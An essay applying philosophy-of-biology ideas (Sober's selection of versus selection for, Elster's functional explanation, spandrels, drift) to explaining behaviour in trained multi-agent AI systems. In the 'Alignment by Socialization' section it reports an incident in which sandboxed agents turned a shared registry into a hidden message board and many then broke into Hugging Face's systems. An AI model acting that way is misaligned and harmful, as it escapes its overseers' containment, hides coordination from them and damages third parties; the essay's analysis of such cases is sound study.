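# Selection of versus selection for in explaining multi-agent AI behavior

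## Sober's distinction and the systems it is applied to

In the philosophy of biology, *selection of* a trait means that individuals with the trait do better on average than individuals without it. *Selection for* a trait means that having the trait causes them to do better, which is a stronger claim. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction in *The Nature of Selection*, his 1984 book on evolutionary theory, to separate traits that spread because of their own effects from traits that spread along with something else. The distinction also applies to groups of AI agents, because training makes some behaviors more common and others rarer.

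Suppose a developer trains a team of software agents on a shared task, such as writing a program before a deadline. The agents can message each other. Early in training they send few messages and the team usually fails, but by the end they send many and it usually succeeds. This pattern could have at least two explanations. The agents may send more messages because messaging helped the team succeed. Or the team may have learned to put more agents to work, which raised the success rate on its own, and more working agents send more messages whether or not the messages make any difference.

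*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system much like this. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and the agents coordinate through a Slack-like message board, direct messages and shared files. Over training, the compute used for communication grew alongside task performance, and the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Zarov and colleagues measure communication per hour of running time, which they note can rise either because the agents communicate more or because more of them are busy. The doubt about the imaginary team therefore applies to this system too.

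### The sorting toy, the heart and the definitions

Sober explained his distinction with a toy. Disks with holes in them divide a closed container into levels, with the widest holes at the top and the narrowest at the bottom. The container holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. If someone turns the toy upside down and shakes it, all the balls collect at one end. If they then turn it right side up and shake it again, the red balls stay at the top, the yellow ones settle in the middle and the green ones fall to the bottom.

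If reaching the bottom counts as success, the green balls succeed. They are also the small balls, so there is selection of green balls and selection of small balls. But a ball gets through a hole because of its size, and a small ball painted red would fall just as far. There is therefore selection for being small but not for being green.

Success in the toy is whatever we stipulate. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) accepts that staying at the top could equally be the aim, in which case there would be selection for being big. Under either aim, size causes the success and color does not. Natural selection involves no such choice, because a trait counts by its effect on survival and reproduction. A developer who decides what to reward is more like the toy's owner. The developer chooses what success is, but that choice doesn't determine which of the team's many habits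 produced it.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) defines both terms. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. Sober points out that the second definition does not use the word "cause". A table showing which individuals have the trait and how well each one did is therefore enough to establish selection of it, but may not be enough to establish selection for it.

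Some invented figures for the message example illustrate the distinction. Of 1,000 training runs, half use large teams and half use small ones. Large teams succeed 70% of the time and small teams 30%, and messaging makes no difference to either. However, 400 of the 500 large teams message heavily, compared with 100 of the 500 small ones. Heavy messagers therefore succeed in 310 of 500 runs (62%), and quiet teams in 190 of 500 (38%). There is selection of heavy messaging by a wide margin, but no selection for it. Training that strengthens whatever makes teams win will produce larger teams, and more messages along with them.

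In a 2010 paper, Sober works through a biological case with the same structure. Some organisms in a population have hearts, which pump blood and make thumping noises, while the others have no hearts and do neither. Some generations later, every organism has a heart. The pumpers were fitter on average, and since the noisemakers are the same organisms, they were fitter on average by exactly the same amount. There was selection of both traits but selection for pumping only. The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that there could be selection for one without the other. The noise is a *byproduct*, a trait that spreads because of its link to something else. Sober would check this experimentally, by stopping hearts from pumping while they still thump, or muffling the thump while they still pump, and seeing how the organisms fare.

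Sober then uses "selection for" to define an *adaptation*. A trait is an adaptation for a task if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because having it caused the performance of that task. Hearts are adaptations for pumping blood, not for making noise. Because the definition depends on a trait's history, its usefulness today is not enough to show that it is an adaptation.

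Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, objects that Sober's toy only filters balls. It holds some back and lets others through, but no ball copies itself, and copying is central to evolution. He proposes a computer game instead. It starts with one blue ball and one red ball of the same size. In each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself, every red ball adds one, and no ball disappears. By the sixth generation there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones. Sober's distinction still applies, since blue balls dominate because their color, not their size, makes them multiply faster. This matters for AI because training mostly makes a behavior more or less frequent and seldom removes it outright.

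### Policies, rewards and teams of agents

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. It is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that went with high rewards become more probable. Developers do not have to specify the actions beforehand, which is a large part of why trained agents develop habits that their developers did not plan and later have to explain.

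*Multi-agent reinforcement learning* places several agents in one environment. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the cooperative version. At each step, all the agents act in parallel, each choosing an action using only what it can observe locally. The team then receives one joint reward, called a *team reward*, which goes equally to every agent. A solution to the problem is a *joint policy*, which consists of all the agents' policies taken together. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a complication that the single-agent case lacks: each agent influences how the others learn, as well as the environment. A message that is useless to a teammate in the first week of training could be valuable in the third, once the teammate has learned to act on it.

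Many newer systems build their agents on language models, which produce text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time and can also run code or post messages. A *pipeline* is a set of language-model agents with assigned roles that pass work to one another. An example in *Stronger-MAS* (2025) is a team of a coder and a tester, where the team reward is the share of a trusted set of tests that the finished program passes. Each agent $i$ trains on a mixture,

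$$r_i = \alpha\, r^{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{loc}},$$

where the last term scores the agent on its own role and $\alpha$ sets how much the team's result counts. Other systems have an *orchestrator*, an agent that decides when to start further agents and what to delegate to them. That is how Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes the general pattern in a survey of the field.

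Avalon-M1's reward has no role-specific term. All its agents run on the same weights and differ only in their starting role description and what they have read since. When a run ends, the training algorithm gives every token from every agent the same credit, based on the whole organisation's result. Zarov and colleagues compare the weights to a gene pool, in which training reinforces successful specialist roles along with their actions.

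With credit this flat, a pointless message in a winning run is pushed up as much as the message that rescued the project. It is also pushed down as much as any other message in a losing run, so over enough runs the pushes should roughly cancel, unless pointless messages tend to occur in winning runs for some other reason. Flat credit alone therefore does not fill a team with noise, but it does mean that the training procedure does not record which messages helped. This is the usual situation. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected and tagged by the unit that receives the reward signal or the credit, only two go down to the individual message, and only one of those estimates how the outcome would have differed had the message been different. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns against reading the counts as estimates for the whole field, but the gap is large.

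*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes an exception, in which the reward attaches to the messages themselves. Agents earn credit for sharing and requesting information, and the credit for a statement goes to the tokens that made it. If informative statements become more common under this scheme, it is fairly clear that there was selection for whatever the scoring procedure treats as informative. The increase would not by itself show that the statements help the team finish its task.

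According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, organisms must vary and their descendants must inherit at least some of that variation. Trained agents have recognisable counterparts to both requirements, since their behaviour varies from run to run and their weights carry changes forward from one update to the next. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) goes further and classes the standard way of training neural networks as cumulative selection on their parameters. Sober's definitions require only bearers of a trait, a measure of how well they do, and a fact about what caused any difference in that measure. The harder problem is deciding what the bearers are, since a single action, an agent and a whole team are all candidates. Papers on AI rarely use Sober's terms, so describing one of their results as selection for or selection of something adds an interpretation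 to the finding.

### What a behavior does, why it arose and why it persists

"The messages are there because they help" can be a claim about the present or about either of two periods in the past, and each claim needs different evidence. Sea turtles' forelegs, for example, are very useful for digging nests, but turtles had forelegs long before any turtle came ashore to nest. Their usefulness for digging today therefore does not explain how they originated.

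Tests on the finished system can show what a behavior does now, and Zarov and colleagues ran several. On a benchmark of difficult mathematical proofs, an organisation with eight hires scored 39.0%, against 23.8% for the same model working as a single agent. Across their benchmarks, however, a single agent that could write as many tokens as the organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain, and eight agents working independently, with a selector to pick among their answers, reached similar average scores. The organisation's clearer advantage was speed. They calculate that it reached those scores about three times sooner than the single agent and nearly twice as soon as the independent ones. Since Avalon-M1 trained against a time limit, speed could well have affected its rewards. But all of these comparisons remove the hiring, the division of labor and the messages together,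 so it is unclear what the messages contribute, and they concern the team as it is after training.

Explaining why the behavior arose means explaining why it first appeared, and reward often doesn't explain that. Avalon-M1's agents had messaging tools, and instructions listing them, from the start. The model had also had a round of supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples, before the collective reward had any effect on it. Its earliest messages presumably came from that training. The information-sharing system above is a clearer example. Its model seldom asked useful questions early in training, so the developers added a few demonstrations of good requests and trained the model partly to imitate them. Imitation explains some of the model's first useful requests, and the reward for requesting can explain why such requests later became more common.

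A behavior's persistence needs its own explanation, because the conditions that made the behavior common can end. Every agent in Avalon-M1 can read a teammate's complete working record. If the agents came to rely on these records halfway through training, most messages would become redundant. If sending messages takes time and time affects the reward, further training should make the redundant ones less frequent. If sending them has almost no effect on the reward, they could remain for as long as training lasts, left over from the period when they helped. By Sober's definition they would still be an adaptation, though a useless one. (Some biologists also apply the word to traits that selection only keeps common, but redundant messages would not qualify on that basis.) Once a developer stops training and fixes the weights, the team keeps its messaging habits, helpful or not, because the weights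 no longer change.

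## What counts as a feedback loop in a multi-agent AI system

A *feedback loop* is a process in which the effects of a behavior change how often that behavior occurs later. The obvious example for AI agents is training, which ends when a developer freezes the weights. Other loops may still affect the agents after that, because developers replace teams of agents that perform poorly and customers stop using systems that fail. If no loop connects a behavior's benefit to its later frequency, the benefit cannot explain why the behavior occurs.

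Social scientists have argued about this for decades under the name *functional explanation*, which means explaining a habit or an institution by what it does for a group. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* finds that such explanations are common in some of the best current research and are sometimes compelling. The political theorist Jon Elster thought most of them fail, and his account of what a successful one would need is a useful starting point for AI.

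### Elster's five conditions

Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, discusses the claim that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. The consequences of one feud cannot explain that feud, because a cause has to come before its effect. But when a behavior recurs, its consequences on one occasion can help cause its next occurrence. Elster names two main ways this happens. In *reinforcement*, an individual repeats what has had pleasant consequences. In *selection*, individuals that behave in one way survive or reproduce better than others, so the behavior becomes more common in later generations.

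In a 1983 book, Elster had listed five conditions, which Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa (2025), in *How to Make a Functionalist Argument*, set out and criticize. A function F explains a behavior in a group if and only if:

1. The behavior has F as an effect.
2. F benefits the group.
3. The people who produce the behavior do not intend F.
4. The group's members do not recognize F, or at least do not recognize that the behavior causes it.
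5. F keeps the behavior going through a causal loop that passes through the group.

Elster thinks most functional explanations fail the fifth condition because the loop is assumed and never demonstrated. Biologists can often take natural selection for granted, but *Ulysses and the Sirens* argues that societies have no general mechanism of that kind, so social scientists have to find the loop case by case.

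A feedback loop is easier to establish for a team of trained agents than for a society, because the team's developers wrote the training program and can inspect it. But not every benefit of a behavior necessarily feeds back into training. Suppose the agents' messages make their work easier for a human to audit, while the reward depends only on whether the finished program passes its tests. Training changes how often the agents send these messages, but the ease of auditing doesn't affect the reward, so it does nothing to sustain the behavior. The fifth condition requires a loop that runs through the particular benefit in question, so a developer who knows only that training took place has not met it.

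The third and fourth conditions fit AI badly. Developers often give agents a message board so that they will coordinate, and keep it because they see that it works. That benefit is both intended and recognized, so Elster's list excludes it. It is also unclear whose intentions count, because the agents send the messages but the developers set up the training that makes those messages frequent. If the agents' intentions count, the explanation depends on whether a language model intends anything, which is a hard question that has little to do with whether the loop exists.

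Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call the two exclusions "an enormous mistake" in social science as well. Hardly any recurring practice has consequences that nobody involved has noticed. The exclusions also protect weak hypotheses from scrutiny, because an effect that nobody intends or recognizes is difficult to check. They would treat intentional design mainly as a source of variation, which explains how a practice began. People may keep reproducing the practice for reasons other than its designer's.

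Their example is the pneumatic bicycle tire, which its designers meant to reduce vibration and producers then presented to other buyers as a way to go faster. They also describe *phantom functions*, such as an amulet's function of warding off ghosts. No amulet has ever done that, so something else must explain why people keep making them. Similarly, developers might add a reviewer agent to a pipeline to catch errors and keep it for years because customers find it reassuring, even if it catches nothing. The developers' original intention would then explain why they added the reviewer but not why they kept it. For AI systems it therefore makes sense to drop the third and fourth conditions and keep the fifth.

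### Cohen and Pettit on explaining without a known history

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history, thought that Elster demanded too much. In his view a functional explanation can rest on a *consequence law*, which has the form

$$(E \rightarrow F) \rightarrow E.$$

The law is that if a practice E would bring about the effect F, then E comes about. The explanation appeals to a fact that holds before the practice exists, that the practice *would* have the effect, so it does not run backward in time. If the practice appears where it would have the effect and is absent where it would not, that is evidence for the law even if nobody knows the mechanism. Cohen pointed out that naturalists before Darwin could reasonably believe that useful organs exist because they are useful, without knowing how usefulness could produce them.

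Suppose a developer gathers this kind of evidence by training teams on 40 tasks, 20 of which would have a higher success rate with messaging. After training, the teams message heavily on those 20 tasks and rarely on the others. A consequence law would explain this pattern, but the 20 tasks could also be the large ones, with bigger teams that alone account for the extra messages. Elster raised this kind of objection against Cohen, arguing that a third factor may produce both a practice and the conditions in which it would be useful. The consequence explanation could therefore be wrong even if the pattern across tasks were perfectly regular.

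The developer can test this without examining the weights. She could train new teams on the large tasks but delay every message until it is too late to act on. If heavy messaging still develops, its usefulness did not produce it. If it doesn't, she has good evidence for the law. Cohen is right that an investigator can have grounds for a functional explanation before finding the mechanism, but a correlation between usefulness and frequency is not enough.

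The philosopher Philip Pettit (2000) makes a different concession to functional explanation. He suggests that a function can explain why a behavior is *resilient*, meaning that it would survive disturbances, even if the function played no part in producing it. If a ball rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them, the posts do not explain its actual path, but they do explain why it would stay roughly on course if something knocked it sideways. Pettit's social example is the golf club. Business people may join because they enjoy golf or because their friends belong, and may never think about the useful contacts they make there. But if they began to go less often, they would notice the loss of business and come back.

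Pettit came to this view by defending rational-choice theory, which explains behavior by people's calculated interests. He had welcomed the theory partly because of the case against functionalism. But people seldom calculate outside markets, so he argued that self-interest is a standby cause, which takes effect when a habit harms people's interests too much. Having accepted that defense, he could hardly deny functionalists the same one.

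A behavior can be resilient without having been selected for. Suppose the coder in a pipeline sends the tester a plan before starting because the first template happened to include that step, and nobody has compared it with an alternative. The developers run a nightly test, and if an edit removed the plan and the score fell, they would put it back. The plan's usefulness then explains why it is likely to survive the next round of edits, but not why it has been there until now. By Sober's definition, there has been no selection for it yet. If the developers stopped running the test, the plan would no longer be resilient. They can check whether it is resilient by deleting the step and seeing whether it returns.

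During training, the loop is active rather than on standby, as if the ball in Pettit's picture were constantly touching the posts. A policy that sends a message 99% of the time still tries silence the other 1%, and the rewards that follow affect its later choices.

### Five loops and their units of selection

The *unit of selection* is whatever a loop keeps, copies or strengthens. Several loops can act on one system, and they do not all have the same unit.

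| Loop | How effects feed back | Unit of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient update | Rewards change the weights | The tendency to take an action in a given situation |
| Copying the best agents | Copies of high scorers replace low scorers | An agent, or a team if the whole team is copied |
| Search over prompts or workflows | A program keeps and varies the high scorers | A prompt or a workflow |
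| Developers' choices | Developers keep versions that score well | A version of the system, or a part that they swap |
| Users' adoption | Users give some systems more work | A system or configuration, together with its copies |

A *policy-gradient* method adjusts a policy's weights directly from the rewards. The computer scientist Ronald Williams published the simplest version, REINFORCE, in 1992. For a team whose agents share one network and one reward, the update after a run is

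$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_i\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\Delta\theta$ is the change in them, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The reward for the run is $R$, and $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward of recent runs, so $R-b$ is positive when the run went better than usual. The policy gave probability $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})$ to the action $a_{i,t}$ that agent $i$ took at step $t$, given its observation $o_{i,t}$. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction to move the weights to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. The two sums add up these directions over all agents and steps. The update makes the actions in a run more probable if the run went better than usual, and less probable if it went worse.

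A tiny example shows what the update strengthens. An agent can either send a message or stay silent, and a single weight sets its probability of messaging, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. It starts at $p = 0.5$, with a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0.4. Suppose that it sends a message and the team wins a reward of 1. The gradient term is $1-p = 0.5$, so the weight rises by $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ and the probability of messaging goes up to about 57%. If instead it had stayed silent and the team had earned nothing, the gradient term would have been $-0.5$, the weight would have risen by 0.2, and the probability would have gone up to about 55%. Averaged over many runs from the same starting point, the change is

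$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,p(1-p)(\bar R_{\text{message}}-\bar R_{\text{silence}}),$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards after messaging and after silence. The baseline has dropped out. The factor $p(1-p)$ is zero when the agent always or never sends messages, because the loop then has no variation to work on. Biologists use an equation of the same form for two competing types in a population, although theirs gives the change in a type's frequency and this one gives the change in a weight.

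The difference in average rewards is also causal, because the agent draws its action at random from the policy's probabilities, much as a coin toss assigns treatment in a medical trial. Over enough runs in the same situation, a difference in reward between messaging and silence can come only from the choice and its effects. In this simple case, the update therefore selects *for* a tendency in Sober's sense. If messages make no difference to reward, the tendency to send them does not change on average. Real training is more complicated because it uses a limited number of runs, and because a network uses the same weights in many situations, so strengthening one tendency shifts others as well.

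Copying also works on larger units. In population-based training, which DeepMind researchers described in 2017, many agents train in parallel, and copies of the better ones periodically replace the worse ones. Elster's arithmetic for foraging animals shows how quickly this kind of process can act. If 10 out of 100 animals forage efficiently and leave ten offspring each, while the other 90 leave five each, the efficient ones make up 100 of the 550 animals in the next generation, or about 18%. At the same rates, they pass 90% after seven generations. A copied agent keeps all its habits, including any that had nothing to do with its score. If the developer copies whole teams, the copies also keep the arrangement among the agents.

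A search over prompts or workflows does not change the model's weights. A prompt is the written instruction an agent receives, and a workflow is how agents call on one another. The search program tries several versions on a set of tasks, keeps those that score best, and produces new versions from them, often by asking a language model for improvements. The new versions are therefore not random in the way mutations are. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa would call this intentional variation, and they would still explain why some versions last by how the versions are scored.

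Developers run a slower version of the same loop by hand when they compare releases and keep the one that scores better. Elster accepts that an intentional agent can do the selecting, as when breeders make dogs docile. The breeders' preferences are then part of the environment. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa mention the bulldog's flat face, which does nothing for the dog's survival and exists to please people. Developers may likewise keep a team of agents because its transcripts look orderly. Looking orderly is then the effect that sustains the behavior, regardless of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

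Developers can also reach designs that an automatic loop would miss. Natural selection, as Elster explains, cannot pass through a harmful intermediate form to reach a better one, because organisms with the harmful form leave no descendants. A new message format may have this problem, since it wastes time until the receiving agents learn to read it. A developer who expects the format to improve results later can accept a month of poor scores, but a program that keeps only the current top scorers would probably discard it.

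### Users' adoption and *Alignment by Socialization*

Users create a feedback loop when their experience of a system affects how much they use it. A customer may give the next job to the agent that completed the last one, and a platform may cut off an agent that broke a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this kind of selection mathematically. Its unit is the *lineage*, a population of copies of one agent, such as the deployed instances of a model or successive versions of a configuration.

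In each generation, every copy faces the same situation and chooses between two actions. The *task action* completes the job, and the *conduct action* observes a rule that the job would break. An assistant might have to decide, for instance, whether to send a confidential document or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, and it is the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves $m$ copies in the next generation, and the others leave none. If a share $f$ of the lineage takes the task action, and the environment rewards that action with probability $p$, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

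$$\log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f).$$

Long-run growth is highest when $f = p$. If users reward the task action 80% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule. A single copy that follows this split earns a reward only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task. But a lineage whose copies all choose the task dies out the first time users reward conduct, which happens after five generations on average. With $m = 2$, a lineage that splits its copies equally stays the same size, because half of them disappear and the other half double. The 80/20 lineage grows by a factor of 1.6 in a good generation and shrinks to 0.4 of its size in a bad one, so its long-run growth is about 21% a generation.

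The result depends heavily on all copies facing the same verdict. If each copy met its own customer with an independent opinion, always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. If all copies face the same verdict in half of the generations, the best share is 0.88. A scandal or a change in the law could affect every instance of an AI model together, but much of the variation among real customers is surely individual. The model also assumes that one wrong action removes a copy completely. It shows what selection by users would favor under these assumptions, but contains no data on what users have favored.

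The environment may not reward what its designers value. If the scorer in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, checks only for task completion, the fastest-growing lineage takes the task action every time. Brennan and colleagues note that this holds whatever objectives the agent began with, because selection acts only on what the agent does.

They connect the sandbox to an incident in the summer of 2026. During a security evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated turned a shared software registry into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the agents' past environment had copied only those that captured their target, the model would predict pressure toward completing the task even where that broke a rule. But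 Brennan and colleagues say plainly that the incident does not establish how the agents acquired their behavior. An independent investigation also found agents helping others at no benefit to themselves. What is missing is Elster's fifth condition, since nobody has shown a loop that made the message board or the helping more common because of what it achieved. (Agents with fixed weights can also pick up habits from one another's messages during a run, which would be a different loop again.)

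Another result concerns two ways in which a population's behavior can change. In the first, a lineage learns. It counts how often users have rewarded the task action and adjusts its share to

$$f = \frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

where $n$ is the number of past generations in that situation, $k$ is the number in which users rewarded the task, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ represent its starting disposition. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a lineage that has seen users reward the task in 8 generations out of 10 sends $9/12$, or 75%, of its copies to the task. In the second, nothing learns at all. The population contains many lineages, each with a fixed share that it never changes, and those whose shares suit the users grow faster. If the starting shares follow the matching statistical distribution, the population's average behavior changes by exactly the same formula.

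An observer who saw only that average could not tell whether the agents had learned or users had switched from some lineages to others. The loop adjusts a disposition within a lineage when agents learn, but it changes how many copies each lineage has when users switch.

### Is strengthening a tendency selection at all?

Many philosophers of biology would say that only the second case is selection. On the traditional view, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favored it, and selection requires things that reproduce. Tendencies in a network do not reproduce. A policy-gradient update slightly changes the parameters of the same network.

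The philosopher Justin Garson considers the reproduction requirement arbitrary. He defines a function as an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction *or* its differential retention in a population. Neurons do not have offspring, but some last longer than others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them functions. The same goes for trial-and-error learning. An infant may discover that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a softer one, and make a habit of it. Elster also uses a crying infant, but as an example of reinforcement, which he distinguishes from selection. They agree about what happens to the infant, but Garson argues for the wider term because both processes let a trait's effects explain its presence and make sense of the idea that a trait can fail to do what it is there for.

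The main objection to Garson's definition is that it is too broad. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, so hardness is differentially retained, yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has a function or that a crumbling rock is malfunctioning. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because one rock's wear doesn't affect the others. Critics then gave examples of rocks that do affect one another's chances of lasting, such as rocks in a pile that grind against each other in the waves, or rocks in a landslide or tumbling machine that collide with many others.

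Garson now replies that members of a population must affect one another through resources they share. Animals at a pool can drink water that others need, or help others to reach it. Colliding rocks damage each other but do not use up anything they both depend on. Garson also argues that going back to requiring reproduction would not avoid the problem. Clay crystals may undergo a form of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, but neither the crystals nor the bearings would have functions in the biologist's sense. Another critic, Pierrick Bourrat, asks why anyone should worry about rocks having functions. Garson answers that a definition of function should fit how biologists use the word, and biologists do not describe rocks as working properly or badly.

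Alternative actions in the same situation seem to meet Garson's revised condition. An agent has a limited number of turns, and a turn spent sending a message can't be spent writing code, so the tendencies to do each compete for turns. The comparison is looser for tendencies in unrelated situations, which never compete for the same turn. A skeptic could add that a network's tendencies are not separate in the way animals in a pool are, because the same weights produce all of them.

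Garson's condition also excludes some cases that look like selection. Bourrat points to a thought experiment by the biologist Richard Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin counted this as natural selection because one strain becomes more common, but the strains do not compete for any resource. Similarly, the blue balls in Luque's computer game multiply faster without taking anything from the red ones, and the lineages in *Alignment by Socialization* grow or shrink independently. Real AI systems compete for customers and computing power, so the condition would usually hold for them. Sober's distinction does not require it, because a trait can cause its bearers to do better whether or not they compete for anything.

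It is therefore reasonable to apply *selection for* to a policy-gradient update. Someone who prefers to call the process reinforcement can accept the same causal claim. If the tendency to send progress reports grew because the reports raised the reward, that effect partly explains why the reports are frequent.

Garson's definition also allows one trait to have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex and later acquired, within one person's life, the function of pursuing cocaine. Something similar can happen in an AI system. Training might lengthen the agents' progress reports because detailed reports help teammates, while users abandon the product because the reports make it slow. Both loops act on the same behavior, so what the reports are for depends on which loop is meant.

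Reinforcement and copying differ in what they can explain about an individual. Following Sober, Garson suspects that natural selection explains why most zebras have stripes but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on its genes and development. A policy-gradient update acts on one network, so the rewards can explain why that network now sends progress reports. If a developer keeps copying the best of a hundred agents, selection explains why most of the hundred send reports, but any one of them does so because it is a copy of an agent that already did.

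## How a behavior can spread without being selected for

Training changes many of a team's habits at once, and it is usually easy to think of a possible use for any one of them. The same is true of an organism's traits. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that their colleagues divided organisms into separate traits and proposed a use for each one. If a proposal failed, they looked for another use and rarely considered that the trait might have none. Gould and Lewontin agreed that natural selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they objected that biologists accepted plausible explanations without testing the alternatives.

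One of Gould and Lewontin's cases is an experiment on mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive toward the dummy the first time, which was also the only time they showed much aggression toward their own mates. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin thought the males might simply have recognized the dummy on later visits. Barash could have checked this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Other researchers later repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and never saw a male attack his mate. They explained the difference with another adaptive story, about how easily males of each species could find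 a new mate.

Explanations of AI behavior can follow the same pattern. Suppose a team's messages get longer during training, and a test shows that the extra length doesn't help teammates coordinate. It might instead help the sender remember its plan. That is worth testing, but so is the possibility that length has no effect on the reward and grew for some other reason.

### Hitchhiking, shared causes, spandrels and drift

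*Hitchhiking* is the spread of a trait because its bearers also happen to have a favored trait, when the two could be separated. In genetics, a useless variant of one gene can become common because it lies close to a useful variant of another gene on the same chromosome. Suppose an AI agent's prompt includes instructions to check every result and to greet its teammates, and the checking earns the agent a high score. A search program that copies the prompt will also spread the greeting, even though the developer could delete it without lowering the score.

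Now suppose the prompt contains a single instruction, "be thorough", which makes the agent both check its results and write long messages. Deleting the instruction would remove both habits. Biologists call it *pleiotropy* when one gene has several effects like this. Gould and Lewontin mention experiments in which breeders chose mice only by body size, and they report that a body 10% heavier came with a brain about 3% heavier. The breeders clearly selected for body size, even though brain size changed too. In a neural network, the shared cause is often a set of weights that affects behavior in several situations.

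A *spandrel* is a byproduct of a system's design that can't be removed without changing the design. Gould and Lewontin took the name from St Mark's in Venice, where the central dome rests on rounded arches. The arches leave four tapering triangular spaces under the dome, one wherever two arches meet at a right angle. Each space contains a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below him pouring water from a pitcher in the narrowest part. The spaces result from resting a dome on arches, and the mosaicists used what was there, although the pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

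Pipelines have spandrels too. If a coder passes its work to a tester, and the tester passes it to a reviewer, the reviewer always acts last. This happens because of the pipeline's order, not because acting last was rewarded. Training won't change it, so the developer would have to reorder the pipeline.

*Drift* is a change in how common a trait is that results from chance. It doesn't require a link to a favored trait, so a trait that spreads this way is not strictly a byproduct. In a small population, one variant of a gene may disappear because the few animals that carried it happened to leave no young. Drift can also eliminate useful traits. Gould and Lewontin put the probability that a new favorable mutation becomes established at about $2s$, where $s$ is its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance. A useful message format may vanish similarly if an agent tries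 it only once, in a run that fails for unrelated reasons.

How much a trait varies can indicate whether it matters. Many mollusks have a pattern of slanting lines or chevrons on their shells, and the paleontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that in most species it does nothing. Some of the patterned clams live buried in sediment, and others have an opaque outer layer that hides the colors. The useless patterns vary a great deal between individuals, much more than in a species where the chevrons serve as camouflage. By this reasoning, if the agents in a trained team all sign off their messages differently, the sign-off probably has little effect on their success.

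Variation between separately trained teams is harder to interpret. Gould and Lewontin describe Caribbean land snails that have evolved thick, white, squat shells on windy coasts by several different developmental routes. The shell is useful in each place, but history may be the only reason different populations took different routes. Two teams may likewise arrive at different message formats that work equally well, even though each team would do worse without its own.

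### When a byproduct becomes useful

A trait may start as a byproduct and acquire a use later. The gaps between the skull bones of young mammals help the head pass through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have the gaps too. Darwin inferred that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later took advantage of them.

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, proposed the word *exaptation* for a trait that is useful now but that selection did not build for its current role. They apply it both to traits that had an earlier function and to traits that had none. Feathers may first have evolved for insulation, which would make their basic design an adaptation for keeping warm but an exaptation for flight. The skull gaps, on Darwin's account, had no earlier function. A trait of this second kind is a *co-opted byproduct*, meaning that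 it began as a byproduct and selection later favored it for an effect of its own.

Gould and Vrba's most detailed example is the spotted hyena. The females have an enlarged clitoris that looks almost exactly like a penis, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female organ had evolved for this greeting. Female spotted hyenas are also larger than males and dominate them, possibly because of high levels of androgens, the hormones that also produce male genitals. Gould and Vrba suggested that the enlarged organ began as a side effect of these hormones and was only later used in the greeting. In support, they cite a 1979 study that found no difference in androgen levels between male and female spotted hyenas, whereas females of two related species had much lower levels than males and normal female genitals.

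They acknowledged that selection for the greeting could instead have raised the hormone levels, with dominance following as a side effect. The hormone measurements fit both versions. It bothered them that nobody had tested the side-effect hypothesis until 1979, even though it was obvious to anyone who knew basic embryology.

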